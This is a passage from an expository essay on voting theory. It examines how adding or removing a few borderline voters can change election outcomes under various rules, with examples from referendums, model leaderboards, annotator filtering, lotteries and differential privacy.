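2. Each voter draws a ranking from those odds, independently of everybody else.
3. A second adversary looks at the votes and may alter up to a fraction ψ of them. In the basic version, ψ is zero.

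The adversaries represent bad luck. The first one picks the odds that make influence most likely, so the theorem describes the worst case on the menu. If the menu's only entry makes every ranking equally likely, the model becomes what theorists call impartial culture, which is the same as the coin toss when there are two options.

The theorem concerns the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. If the bridge beats the tunnel by 520 votes to 480, it leads by 40 votes, but its margin of victory is 21 voters, because each person who switches sides cuts the lead by two.

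*Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2018) relates the margin of victory to the winner's lead in points under scoring rules. If a first place earns s points and a last place earns none, a margin of victory of M implies a lead of at least s × (M − 1) points and at most 2 × s × M. In the earlier Borda example with 21 members, B led by 6 points and a first place earned 3, so M had to be 1, 2 or 3, and it is 2. The paper also shows that M, as a share of the electorate, can be estimated from a random sample of votes, and that the sample need not grow with the electorate. A few thousand votes are enough for an error of ten percentage points. Halving the error takes about four times as many votes, so a small sample can identify a landslide but is a poor way to find out whether a handful of borderline members could matter.

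Xia's main theorem about elections covers scoring rules with whole-number points, instant runoff, maximin, Copeland and several other rules. Suppose that ψ is zero and that some mixture of the odds on the menu makes every ranking equally likely. In a large election with n voters, the worst-case chance that some set of at most B voters could change the winner then lies between two fixed multiples of B/√n or 1, whichever is smaller. These multiples do not depend on n.

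The earlier picture of profiles as points explains the formula, with numbers of voters in place of shares. An electorate's point varies randomly around its expected position, by about √n in each direction. The winner changes at walls where two options tie, and B voters can push the point across a wall only if it lies within roughly B of that wall. If a wall passes close to the expected position, the probability that the point lies that near the wall is of the order of B/√n. Once B reaches √n, it is as large as the random variation, and the probability is no longer small.

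The full version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, covers changes in membership as well as switched votes. It includes adding up to B votes and deleting up to B votes, either to unseat the winner or to elect a chosen option that was not already winning. The order is again B/√n, though the theorem leaves out the version of Copeland that gives no points for ties. The added votes may contain any rankings, as if there were an unlimited supply of borderline members of every opinion, so a real group of borderline members will usually have less power than the theorem allows.

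Some changes of winner are less likely than others. Under nearly all scoring rules with n voters and m options, the chance that B voters who would welcome a win for the last-placed option can make it win by misreporting their preferences is of the order of (B/√n)^(m − 1). If B is a tenth of √n and there are four options, that chance is about one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors, compared with one in ten for changing the winner at all.

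### When influence vanishes and when it persists

These results depend on the expected vote being close to a tie. Suppose instead that each voter independently has a 52% chance of preferring the bridge. With 10,000 voters, the bridge's expected lead is 400 and chance typically moves it by about 100, so ten extra voters could reverse the result in fewer than one in 30,000 elections. With a million voters, the expected lead is 40,000 and chance typically moves it by only 1,000, so the probability that ten extra voters could reverse the result is less than 1 in 10^300.

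A tie is now far outside the range of likely results. Xia shows that when no mixture of the allowed voting probabilities produces a tie, the chance that a change of membership could alter the result shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. In cases like this one, that chance stays negligible until B reaches a fixed share of the electorate, here 4% if the extra voters all oppose the bridge. Above that share, a reversal is possible in nearly every election.

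The answer changes again if the second adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the votes. In a coin-toss election with a million voters, 1% of the votes is 10,000, ten times the typical lead. The adversary can therefore bring almost any such election close enough to a tie that a single voter can change the winner, and the chance of influence stays above some fixed positive number however large the electorate becomes. This holds only if the fraction is large enough to reach a tie. In the 52% example, altering 3% of the votes would be enough, but altering 1% would only cut the bridge's expected lead from 4% of the electorate to 2%, and influence would still be exponentially unlikely.

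A vague boundary resembles this last model in that the number of borderline members tends to grow with the core. It differs if nobody is choosing the borderline members with the result in mind.

For an electorate of 8 billion people, √n is about 89,000. If everyone's ranking were random, a suitably chosen set of that size, or about one person in 89,000, would have a substantial chance of being able to change the winner. This figure is only an illustration, because Xia does not calculate the constants and warns that they may be exponentially large in the number of options. The basic model also assumes that voters make up their minds independently, although real people are influenced by the same newspapers, churches and governments. Xia cites the political scientist Hannu Nurmi's view that models like impartial culture "are poor proxies of political electorates".

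### Newcomers who simply arrive

The theorem is about whether some set of B voters could change the winner. When a town admits its second-home owners, it gets whoever owns a second home. The chance that such newcomers do change the winner is easy to work out if everybody tosses a coin. (This calculation is original and uses the usual bell-curve approximation for large groups.)

1. Let n core members and B newcomers each toss a fair coin between the bridge and the tunnel. The core's lead for the bridge, X, has a typical size of √n. The newcomers' lead for the bridge, Y, has a typical size of √B. Either can be negative.
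2. The newcomers reverse the result if Y has the opposite sign to X and is larger in size.
3. Divide X by √n and Y by √B, and plot the two numbers as a point on a plane. Every direction from the centre is now equally likely.
4. The reversals fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(√(B/n)) at the centre. Together they take up this share of the full circle:

chance of a reversal = arctan(√(B/n)) / π.

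If the newcomers add 1% to the electorate, the chance that they change the result is 3.2%. The chance is 0.3% if they add one person per 10,000, about 10% if they add a tenth, and 25% if they are as numerous as the core. It depends only on the ratio of newcomers (B) to core members (n), so it is the same for a town and a continent with the same ratio.

Newcomers hand-picked to oppose the winner reverse the result far more often than newcomers who vote at random. If a million core members vote by coin toss, the winner's lead is usually around 1,000, so adding 10,000 newcomers who all oppose the winner would reverse practically every election. If the newcomers also vote by coin toss, their votes mostly cancel out and leave a net lead of around 100, which is usually too small to change the result.

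Newcomers' votes do not cancel out in this way when they lean toward the same side. Suppose each newcomer votes for the tunnel with a probability slightly above one half, while each core member still votes by tossing a fair coin. The table gives the chance of a reversal when the newcomers add 1% to the electorate.

| Core members | Newcomers | Newcomers split 50–50 | 51–49 for the tunnel | 55–45 for the tunnel |
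|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 3.2% | 8.0% | 34% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 48% | 50% |

If the newcomers lean 51 to 49, the lean makes no visible difference in a small town. In a country of 100 million, it produces an expected lead of 20,000 votes among them, twice the typical lead in the core. The chance that the newcomers change the result stops rising at 50% because the core chooses the tunnel half the time anyway, and the newcomers then only add to its lead.

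So if each core member is equally likely to prefer the bridge or the tunnel, a large electorate is no safer than a small one against random arrivals, and much less safe against arrivals with a shared lean. A small lean in the core can change this. If each core member prefers the bridge with a probability of 52%, a million of them give it a lead of about 40,000 votes, which 10,000 newcomers could not reverse even if they all voted for the tunnel.

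### Shaking real votes

How close real elections come to a tie is therefore an empirical question. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) mentions a Wikipedia list of 313 political elections with a gap of less than 0.1% of the voters, and cites an estimate that one voter in 15,000 casts a decisive vote in American state elections. The list doesn't show how common close elections are, because it leaves out the elections that weren't close, but the second figure suggests that very close results are unusual but not extremely rare.

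Their own study measures how well a winner survives random noise. They randomly alter every ranking, with small changes more likely than large ones, and count how often the original winner still wins over 500 repetitions at each level of noise. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for the smallest change that would change the winner, which is a worst case, whereas this method shows the effect of ordinary errors and changes of mind.

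On artificial elections, Copeland tended to produce the most robust winners, followed by Borda, a rule called Bucklin, instant runoff and, in last place, plurality. The real data included seasons of the Formula 1 motor-racing championship, where each race acts as a voter and ranks the drivers. In some seasons, an average of just five random swaps between neighbouring drivers, spread over the whole season, gave the champion a 22% chance of losing the title. (A season has few races, so five swaps is less trivial than it would be in a national election.)

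The electorate in this study never changes, so its results apply only partly to changes of membership. For example, the study considers a case where option a leads option b by 50 first places to 49. If a's supporters all rank b second, one of them can make b win by swapping the top two options. If they all rank b last, one of them would have to move b from last place to first. Random noise in the rankings is therefore far more likely to make a lose in the first case, but two newcomers who vote for b reverse the result in both.

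Ranking the rules by robustness may also give a different order for newcomers than for swaps within a ballot. With ten options, swapping two adjacent options on one ballot changes the gap between any two options by at most 2 Borda points, but a new voter can change it by 9. Under plurality, a swap can change the gap by 2 votes and a new voter can change it by only 1. A fair test of which rules newcomers affect least would have to add and remove whole voters.

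*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) studies seven rules that elect a committee from lists of approved candidates. When one voter approves one more candidate, at most one seat changes under plain approval voting, in which the candidates with the most approvals win, but the entire committee can change under each of the other six rules.

One of those six, satisfaction approval voting, only adds up points, which makes the result surprising. Each voter has one point, divided equally among the candidates they approve. An extra approval therefore reduces the share that goes to each other candidate the voter approves, and if several front-runners depend on the same voter, they can all fall behind at once. These are worst cases, and the paper gives no estimate of how often they occur. Under plain approval voting, admitting a newcomer who approves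 only one candidate has exactly the same effect as adding one approval, so it can change at most one seat.

### Choosing whose judgments count

In an extreme case of a hand-picked set, Huang and colleagues changed the leader of a language-model ranking by removing two votes, 0.003% of the total. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once when a visitor asked how to package Python code and once when a student wanted ideas for C++ projects. Without those two defeats, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview at the top.

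The statistical method behind the ranking uses only which models were compared and which one won, not what the visitor asked. A strong model's score falls further when it loses to a weak model than when it loses to an equally strong one.

A study of annotators comes closer to an honest dispute about whose judgments should count. It uses data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li and colleagues deliberately included many contested cases, and nearly two-thirds of the requests came from the middle three of eleven levels of intended harm.

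In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if only consistent annotators count. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's judgments.) For each annotator, they compared how much the ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random groups of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half. For each request, they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether the majority rated it above 50.

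Drawing annotators only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes 18.6% of the labels, but this appears to combine both comparisons, which together make 28 changes, or 18.7% of 150.

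Even 11% is a lot, but three features of the study make it unsurprising. The requests were already contested, the panels had only five members, and the filter removed half the electorate, which is more than a small change of membership. The filter seems to test only the quality of people's judgments, but it also selected for stricter ones, because the more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering this way would produce better models.

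Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits, such as education, gender and politics, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when they allowed the traits to interact. They caution that most of the variation was between requests, which an annotator's traits could not have explained. Still, an employer that debated its annotators' age or education might overlook a consistency filter that changed the answers more.

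### The United Kingdom's 2016 referendum

In political disputes over membership, the excluded people usually haven't cast votes that could be counted. In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union by 17.4 million votes to 16.1 million, a margin of about 1.27 million. People aged 16 and 17 could not vote, and neither could most citizens of other EU countries living in Britain, though Irish, Maltese and Cypriot residents could. Both groups could vote in Scotland's independence referendum two years earlier, so an electorate that included them was plausible.

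About 1.5 million people were 16 or 17. At the general turnout of 72%, they would have cast roughly 1.1 million votes, fewer than the margin. Admitting them alone would therefore not have changed the result, even if all those votes had been for remain.

Resident EU citizens were a larger group, at roughly 3 million including children, so their effect on the result would have depended on how many voted and how they split. If 1.5 million had voted, about 92% would have had to choose Remain to reverse the result on their own. If 16- and 17-year-olds had also voted, and had split 70–30 for Remain, roughly as polls suggest the youngest actual voters did, Leave's lead would have fallen to about 840,000. Remain would then have needed slightly more than 78% of the EU citizens' votes to win.

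Such a split is plausible, since EU citizens' own right to live in Britain was at stake. But nobody knows how many would have voted, and a modest change in turnout changes the required split a lot. If only a million had voted, Remain would have needed to win them 92–8, even with the teenagers' votes. The wider electorate might therefore have reversed the result, but lowering the voting age alone almost certainly would not have.

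Any such estimate also depends on the assumption that adding new votes would not have changed the existing ones. But campaigns would have courted the 3 million extra residents, other voters might have resented their inclusion, and some people who stayed at home might have turned out. A poll of the excluded residents can give some indication of how they lean, but not of how their inclusion would have changed other people's votes.

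### New Caledonia's restricted electorate

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, shows that how easily a change in membership could overturn a result can depend on whether the change adds or removes voters. In October 2020 its voters rejected independence by 81,503 to 71,533, a margin of 9,970. Only people with long-standing ties to the territory could vote, which excluded roughly 35,000 people on the general electoral roll.

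That is more than three times the margin, so in principle the excluded people could have reversed the result. If all of them had voted, they would have had to support independence by about 64% to 36% to do so. But many had come from mainland France, and observers on both sides expected them to oppose independence heavily, so admitting them would almost certainly have widened the margin. An electorate limited to the indigenous Kanak people, who make up about 40% of the population and mostly support independence, would very probably have chosen it.

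The next referendum, in December 2021, shows that a result may not reflect people's preferences. The main independence parties boycotted it, turnout fell from 86% to 44%, and 96.5% of the votes were against independence. Most of the people who stayed away had an undisputed right to vote.

The argument has since moved to the provincial elections, which have a separate restricted roll. In 2024, a French plan to open that roll to people with ten years' residence set off deadly riots. A narrower law in 2026 automatically added people who were born in New Caledonia and were already on the general roll (Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère, *PROVINCIALES. Inscription automatique des natifs calédoniens sur la LESP*). France's Constitutional Council upheld the law on 28 May, and Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) put the number of new voters at 10,575.

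Slightly fewer people, 10,519, were eventually registered, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026). They voted for the first time on 28 June. They made up about 5.5% of the final roll, which had 192,584 names according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026).

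Unlike the excluded residents in Britain, these people did vote, but the ballot is secret and officials count their votes together with everyone else's. So nobody can subtract them to find out what the old electorate would have chosen. Given their number, though, removing the new voters could change the gap between two parties by at most 10,519 votes across the territory, and by less in any one province. A party with a larger lead would still have been ahead without them, provided that everyone else had voted the same way.

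## Can any rule prevent sudden changes between fixed options?

Even if reversals are rare, a group with a vague boundary might want a rule under which a few people whose membership is doubtful can never cause one. A rule that always picks a single option from a fixed list can guarantee this only by ignoring what the members want.

### One member always makes the difference

Suppose a rule picks option a for an electorate E and option b for an electorate F. Start with E and add the missing members of F one at a time. Then remove, one at a time, the people who belong only to E. The outcome is a at the start and b at the end, so it changes at some step, and every step adds or removes one person. (If somebody belongs to both groups but has different preferences in each, treat the two versions as two people.)

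In the earlier vote that the bridge won by 40, the tunnel wins once 41 more tunnel supporters join. With more than two options, the outcome may pass through others between a and b, but this makes the change more gradual only if the options lie on a scale.

Only a constant rule, which picks the same option for every electorate, prevents sudden changes. Any other rule has a sudden change somewhere, though its designers can choose where. Suppose a town builds a bridge unless at least two-thirds of voters want a tunnel. With 599 votes for the tunnel and 300 against, the bridge wins, but one more vote for the tunnel would change the result. When opinion is evenly split, however, a few voters whose membership is in doubt can't affect the outcome. The drawback is that the rule favours the bridge. Target rules move the sudden change further still, to the point where everybody agrees.

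So the argument shows that a sudden change exists somewhere among all possible electorates, but not that a particular group's borderline members can cause one.

### Letting the winners overlap

A rule that can return several tied winners could change its outcome in stages. One might require that when a single member joins, at least one of the old winners still wins, so that f(P) and f(P + i) always have an option in common. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* uses this condition, under the name "no single voter overrides", to characterise approval voting.

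Plurality and approval voting both satisfy it, because a newcomer adds at most one vote to any option. Under plurality, if x leads with 40 votes and y has 39, a newcomer who votes for y produces a tie, and x is still among the winners.

The Borda count doesn't prevent sudden changes. If a lone member ranks the options x, y, z, then x wins with 2 points to y's 1 and z's 0. A newcomer with the ranking y, z, x changes the totals to 2, 3 and 1, so y wins outright. The same can happen in a huge electorate. Three members with the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y add 3 points to every option, so adding a million such trios to the original member would still leave x only one point ahead of y, and the newcomer would still make y win.

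The middle place causes the trouble because it lets members build up a lead of one point, while a single newcomer can shift the gap by two. Under plurality, every lead is a whole number of votes and a newcomer can shift a gap by at most one. The paper proves that, among rules with reinforcement and equal treatment, only those that count endorsements satisfy overlap. These rules ignore everything else a ballot might contain, such as whether an option came second or last.

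The same trade-off appears when placing politicians on a left-right line, given lists of which politicians each voter approves. Delemazure, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared five rules for doing this in *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots*. Ideally, every voter would approve an unbroken stretch of the line. Only one of the five rules satisfies the overlap condition, which they call stability. It picks the line that requires discarding the fewest ballots, so a ballot that almost fits the line counts the same as one that fits badly. Under the other four rules, adding a fourth ballot to a particular set of three replaces every line the rule had chosen. Delemazure and colleagues don't assume that stability is always good, because a stable rule may disregard too much information.

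Overlap achieves little for a town that has to choose one option to build. Two newcomers can still change the winner from x alone to y alone, with a tie between x and y after the first arrives. If the town breaks ties in favour of x, its choice switches from x to y when the second newcomer arrives.

### Drawing a member at random

Lotteries do better at preventing sudden changes. Under the earlier rule of adopting a randomly drawn member's favourite, called random dictatorship, k newcomers who join n core members can shift at most k/(n + k) of the total probability.

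The person drawn from the enlarged group is a core member with probability n/(n + k), and every core member is then equally likely, just as before the newcomers came. The result can differ only in the remaining k/(n + k) of cases. With 8 billion core members and 80 million newcomers, that is just under 1%, even if all 80 million want the same thing. If k is the total number of borderline members, the same limit holds between any two boundaries that include the whole core, whether the boundary is nested or free.

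No rule that always gives unanimous groups what they want can guarantee smaller shifts in probability than random dictatorship when one member replaces another. Suppose all n members support the bridge, and tunnel supporters replace them one at a time. The probability of choosing the bridge must fall from 1 to 0 in n steps, so at least one step must lower it by 1/n or more. Random dictatorship lowers it by exactly 1/n at every step.

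The group still has to hold the draw, but it can arrange the draw so that the boundary rarely matters. It lists everybody who might belong, in random order, and the first member on the list decides. If a core member comes first, that person decides, wherever the boundary lies. With 80 million borderline members and 8 billion core members, this happens 99% of the time. In the other 1%, a borderline member comes first, and the dispute about that person's membership may determine the outcome. Once the order is fixed, the rule is deterministic, so the one-step argument applies again. The group should therefore settle its boundary before anybody sees the list.

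Random dictatorship has other attractions. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite a well-known consequence of a theorem by Allan Gibbard. Random dictatorships are the only lottery rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences and the draw never picks an option when everybody prefers another. (This requires at least three options.)

But an option that 1% of members love and the other 99% dread has a 1% chance of winning, while a compromise that everybody ranks second has no chance. Few people would choose a president this way, as Brandl and colleagues acknowledge, though a small group that often has to decide where to meet might not mind. They also point out that the probabilities can stand for shares of something divisible, such as a budget or a radio station's airtime. In that case nobody has to hold a draw, and a small change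 in membership changes the actual outcome only slightly.

### Limiting each person's effect on the odds

Differential privacy comes from computer science, where researchers use it to publish statistics without exposing anyone's personal data. It requires that the published result would have been almost as likely without any particular person. Ligett (2016), in *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, defines it for the addition or removal of one person, which is the version that suits a changing electorate. A randomised rule M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two profiles P and P′ that differ by one person and any set S of outcomes,

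Pr[M(P) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(P′) is in S].

For small ε, the factor e^ε is only slightly above 1, so one person can change a probability by only a small percentage of its value. When k people join one after another, the factors multiply to e^(kε).

A deterministic rule fails this test unless it is constant, because at some step an option's probability jumps from 0 to 1, and no finite factor turns 0 into 1. Random dictatorship also fails, because if the ferry is nobody's favourite, its probability is 0 until a newcomer who prefers it joins. Under differential privacy, an option that could ever win must always have some chance of winning, even if everybody hates it. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) proves limits on how efficient a private rule can be if it treats all options alike, and includes a private variant of random dictatorship.

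The standard way to make a private choice from a list is the exponential mechanism. Suppose each member rates every option from 0 to 1, and let U(x) be the total for option x. The mechanism draws an option at random, with

probability of x proportional to e^(ε × U(x) / 2).

Options with higher totals are more likely to be chosen, and a larger ε makes the option with the highest total more likely to win. (If ratings had a wider range, the exponent would have to be divided by the most that one person can change a total.) However, the draw sometimes picks an inferior option. *Permute-and-Flip* (McKenna and Sheldon, 2020) gives the standard bound for m options. The probability that the chosen option's total falls short of the highest total by at least (2/ε) × (ln m + t) is at most e^(−t).

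Take 8 billion core members, 80 million borderline members, ten options and an ε of one hundred-millionth. (These figures and those below are original calculations.)

1. All the borderline members together have kε = 0.8, so they can change any probability by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2.
2. For 95% confidence, t is about 3.0. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the bound is 200 million × 5.3, or about 1.06 billion points.
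3. Spread over 8 billion people, that is about 13% of the rating scale per head.

Only proportions matter here too, so a town of 8,000 with 80 borderline members gets the same guarantee and loss bound with an ε of 0.01.

How much the mechanism gives up in practice depends on how far ahead the best option is. The table assumes 8 billion members, the same ε, and nine other equally good options.

| Lead of the best option, as a share of the scale per head | Chance that the mechanism picks it |
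|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 15% | 98% |

Probabilities that can change by a factor of 2.2 are not very steady, either. To stop the borderline members from changing any probability by more than 1% of its value, ε would have to be about eighty times smaller. If every person on Earth then rated one option 1 and the other nine 0, that option would have a 15% chance of winning.

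The standard formula limits newcomers' influence more than the guarantee requires. The 2 in the exponent allows for a person who raises one option's total and lowers the others'. Newcomers with ratings between 0 and 1 can't lower any total, so the true factor in the example is e^0.4, or about 1.5. The group could therefore drop the 2, keep the guarantee of 2.2 and halve the loss bound to under 7%.

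McKenna and Sheldon propose a mechanism that is never worse than the exponential mechanism. It goes through the options in random order, tosses a biased coin for each, and picks the first option to get heads. The best option always gets heads, and other options are less likely to the further they fall short of the best. The exponential mechanism is equivalent to the same procedure except that rejected options can be drawn again, which gives weak options more chances. The new mechanism cuts the expected loss by up to half, but McKenna and Sheldon show that its worst-case expected loss is still at least a quarter of the usual bound for the exponential mechanism.

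People also have a reason to exaggerate their ratings. Huang and Kannan (2012) proved in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* that the exponential mechanism can be run so that people do best by reporting honestly. Their version generalises the VCG mechanism, in which people pay for the loss their preferences impose on others.

A group that has only rankings can apply the same idea to an ordinary voting rule. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) studied how large the margin of victory must be before a private version of a rule reliably returns the usual winner. Like Xia, they measure the margin by the number of voters who would have to switch to change the result. Their general method needs a margin of about (2/ε) × ln((m + 1)/γ), where m is the number of options and γ is the acceptable chance of error. With ten options,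 a 5% chance of error and the same tiny ε, the margin must be about 1.1 billion voters. Under plurality with 8 billion voters, the winner would need a lead of roughly 27% of the vote.

Hillebrand and colleagues' model keeps the number of voters fixed and lets people change their ballots, so it doesn't directly cover newcomers. Their results suggest that the serious drawback is not limited to ratings. They prove that, for several common rules, every private method needs a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of options, as theirs does. For instant runoff, they also prove, under a standard assumption about computing, that no fast method can match the accuracy of their general one.

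### A lottery that still jumps

Using a lottery does not by itself make a rule's outcome steady. The maximal lotteries rule, which Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s, sometimes randomises, but its outcome can change completely when one or two people join.

To define it, imagine a contest between two lotteries, p and q. Draw one option from each and hold a head-to-head vote between them. A lottery p is maximal if, on average over many draws, its options do at least as well in these votes as those of any rival lottery q. In symbols, let M(x, y) be the number of members who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Then p is maximal if

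the sum over all x and y of p(x) × M(x, y) × q(y) is at least 0, for every lottery q.

A maximal lottery always exists, even when majorities run in a circle.

Because the rule elects any Condorcet winner with certainty, it is the same as majority voting when there are two options. If the bridge leads the tunnel by 501 votes to 500, two newcomers who prefer the tunnel reduce the bridge's probability of winning from 1 to 0. Under random dictatorship, they would reduce it from 50.05% to 49.95%.

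Sudden changes can also occur when the rule randomises. Suppose two members rank three options a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a and two rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three and c beats a by three. The maximal lottery gives a and b a probability of 3/7 each and c a probability of 1/7. If two more people with the ranking b, c, a join, b beats both rivals and its probability rises from 3/7 to 1. The two newcomers would have the same effect in an electorate of over two million, because adding a million pairs of members with opposite rankings changes none of the majority margins.

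This is awkward because maximal lotteries otherwise have an excellent claim to be the right lottery rule. Brandl and colleagues proved that it is the only one, given some background conditions, that satisfies both of the following:

- Population-consistency: a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, under which the merged group may also choose lotteries that the two groups did not share.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of an option doesn't affect the probabilities of the other options, and the variants share their probability as the rule would share it if they were the only options.

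Random dictatorship violates the second condition. Suppose half a town wants the tunnel and the other half wants a bridge, preferably a stone one. Random dictatorship gives the tunnel and the stone bridge a 50% chance each. The tunnel's supporters have no say in which bridge gets the other 50%, even if nearly all of them prefer steel to stone.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, carried the theorem over from a model based on shares of the population to ordinary finite electorates. One of their background conditions is a weak form of the continuity condition described earlier. It doesn't prevent jumps, because it governs only what happens at ties. When the bridge and the tunnel are tied, every lottery between them is maximal, so the rule can go from one extreme to the other through a single tied profile. The next voter to join then decides the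 outcome with certainty because, as Brandl and Brandt note, whenever several lotteries are maximal, adding one voter with any ranking leaves only one.

The rule leaves the outcome to chance only when no option beats all the others, which makes it both sensitive and easier to accept. Real elections usually have such a winner, so the rule seldom uses chance, while random dictatorship uses it in almost every election. Between these two extremes there are infinitely many rules for two options, which differ in how steeply the bridge's probability of winning rises as its support passes one half. With a steeper rise, the minority's choice wins by luck less often, but a few doubtful members can change the odds more when support is near one half.

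### What a reversal costs

A group might instead accept that reversals will happen and ask how much it stands to lose. If it chooses the option with the highest sum of utilities, the average loss is small when newcomers are few relative to core members. Suppose everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and x is the best option for the n core members. If the group keeps x although k newcomers should have counted, it loses an average of at most k/(n + k) per person, compared with the best option for the enlarged group.

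The proof is short. Let y be the best option for the enlarged group.

1. Among the core, y's total is no higher than x's, because x was the best option there.
2. Each newcomer rates y above x by at most 1, so among the newcomers y's total is at most k higher than x's.
3. In the enlarged group, y's total is therefore at most k higher than x's. Dividing by the n + k members gives k/(n + k).

Suppose 1,000 core members rate the bridge at 0.61 on average and the tunnel at 0.60, and 60 newcomers rate them at 0.2 and 0.9. The bridge leads by 610 points to 600 among the core, but the tunnel leads by 654 to 622 when the newcomers are included. Building the bridge anyway loses 32 points, or about 0.03 per person, which is below the bound of 60/1,060, or about 0.057. The loss would approach the bound if the core were almost indifferent and every newcomer rated the tunnel at 1 and the bridge at 0.

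The opposite mistake does about as little harm. If the group builds the tunnel and the newcomers turn out not to be members, the core loses at most k/n per head, because the newcomers could only have changed the outcome if the core's totals for the two options were within k points of each other.

With 8 billion core members and 80 million borderline members, drawing the boundary in the wrong place lowers average welfare by less than 1% of the scale. The exponential mechanism can easily lower it more. In the table, when the best option leads by 5%, the mechanism fails to choose it 55% of the time, an expected loss of nearly 3%. So a group that cares only about average welfare has little reason to accept that loss in exchange for steadier odds. Other groups may have reasons to accept it, such as wanting to remove the incentive to fight over who belongs.

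The bound applies only if the group chooses by the sum of utilities, so it does not cover majority voting. Suppose 50 people rate the tunnel at 1 and the bridge at 0, while 49 rate the tunnel at 0.50 and the bridge at 0.51. The tunnel wins by 50 to 49. If two more people join with the same ratings as the 49, the bridge wins by 51 to 50, and average welfare falls by 0.49, almost half the scale.

It also needs utilities that are comparable between people and limited in size. If one newcomer's utilities could run from 0 to 1,000, that newcomer could outweigh hundreds of core members, and the loss from leaving the newcomer out could be just as large. Restricting everybody to a scale from 0 to 1 prevents this by assumption, but somebody still has to decide that the worst outcome for one person is as bad as the worst outcome for another. That may be the hardest part if some borderline members are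 very unlike the core.

Finally, a small average loss can include large losses for individuals. Suppose 501 members rate the bridge at 1 and the tunnel at 0, and 500 rate them the other way round. If two newcomers share the second view, the tunnel becomes the better choice by one point in total. Average welfare hardly depends on which one the town builds, but switching to the tunnel gives 501 people the option they rate at 0 instead of the one they rate at 1.

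## Which rules keep a point on a scale steady?

A group that chooses a number, such as a budget or a library's weekly opening hours, can adjust its decision slightly when a few people join, but not every rule keeps the change small. The two most familiar rules, the mean and the median, are each steady in conditions where the other is not.

### The mean and the median

By the earlier averaging formula, k newcomers who join n core members can move the mean by at most k/(n + k) of the width of a scale with fixed ends. Without fixed ends, they can move it any distance. Suppose 100 club members each propose an annual budget for the club, and the mean is £30,000. A newcomer who wants a budget of £50,000 can raise the mean to that amount by proposing £2.05 million.

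The median depends on the members' order, not on the distances between them. Each newcomer shifts the middle of the ordering by half a place, so k newcomers shift it by at most k/2 places. This shift moves the median only slightly where opinions are close together, but can move it far if it crosses a gap. For example, with 50 members at 0 and 51 at 10, the median is 10, but adding two members at 0 moves it to 0.

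The table adds a trimmed mean, which drops the ten highest and ten lowest positions and averages the rest. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

| Rule | 50 members at 0 and 51 at 10; two join at 0 | 101 members spread evenly from 0 to 10; two join at 0 | The same 101 members; two join at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.05 to 4.95 | 5 to 4.9 | 5 to 24.3 |
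| Median | 10 to 0 | 5 to 4.9 | 5 to 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.06 to 4.94 | 5 to 4.9 | 5 to 5.1 |

The trimmed mean does well in all three cases, but like the ordinary mean, it rewards exaggeration. A member who wants 6 when the outcome is 5 can raise the outcome by asking for 8. Under the median, that member is already above the middle, so asking for 8 doesn't change the outcome.

It is also easy to check how far a free boundary can move the median. The median moves furthest when the boundary admits borderline members from only one side of the core's median. Suppose the core's median is 30 library hours and 40 borderline members want more. Admitting them can raise the outcome by at most 20 places in the core's own ordering. If the core member 20 places above the middle wants 31 hours, no boundary can raise the outcome by more than one hour.

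### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure how well a rule withstands bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can move the result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is practically zero for the mean, since one extreme value is enough. It is about 10% for a mean that drops 10% of the values at each end, and 50% for the median. Applied to membership, this means the median stays between the core's lowest and highest positions as long as core members outnumber newcomers.

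A rule can beat 50% only if it takes names into account or doesn't always move with its members when they all shift by the same amount. Otherwise it can be captured when newcomers outnumber the core, because the positions alone don't show which group is which. A rule that always picks 30 hours, for example, can't be captured, but it ignores every member's position.

But the breakdown point is a poor guide to the effect of small changes in membership. The median has the highest breakdown point of the three rules in the table, yet two newcomers moved it from one end of the range of opinion to the other. Also, no result can move arbitrarily far on a scale with fixed ends, such as opening hours.

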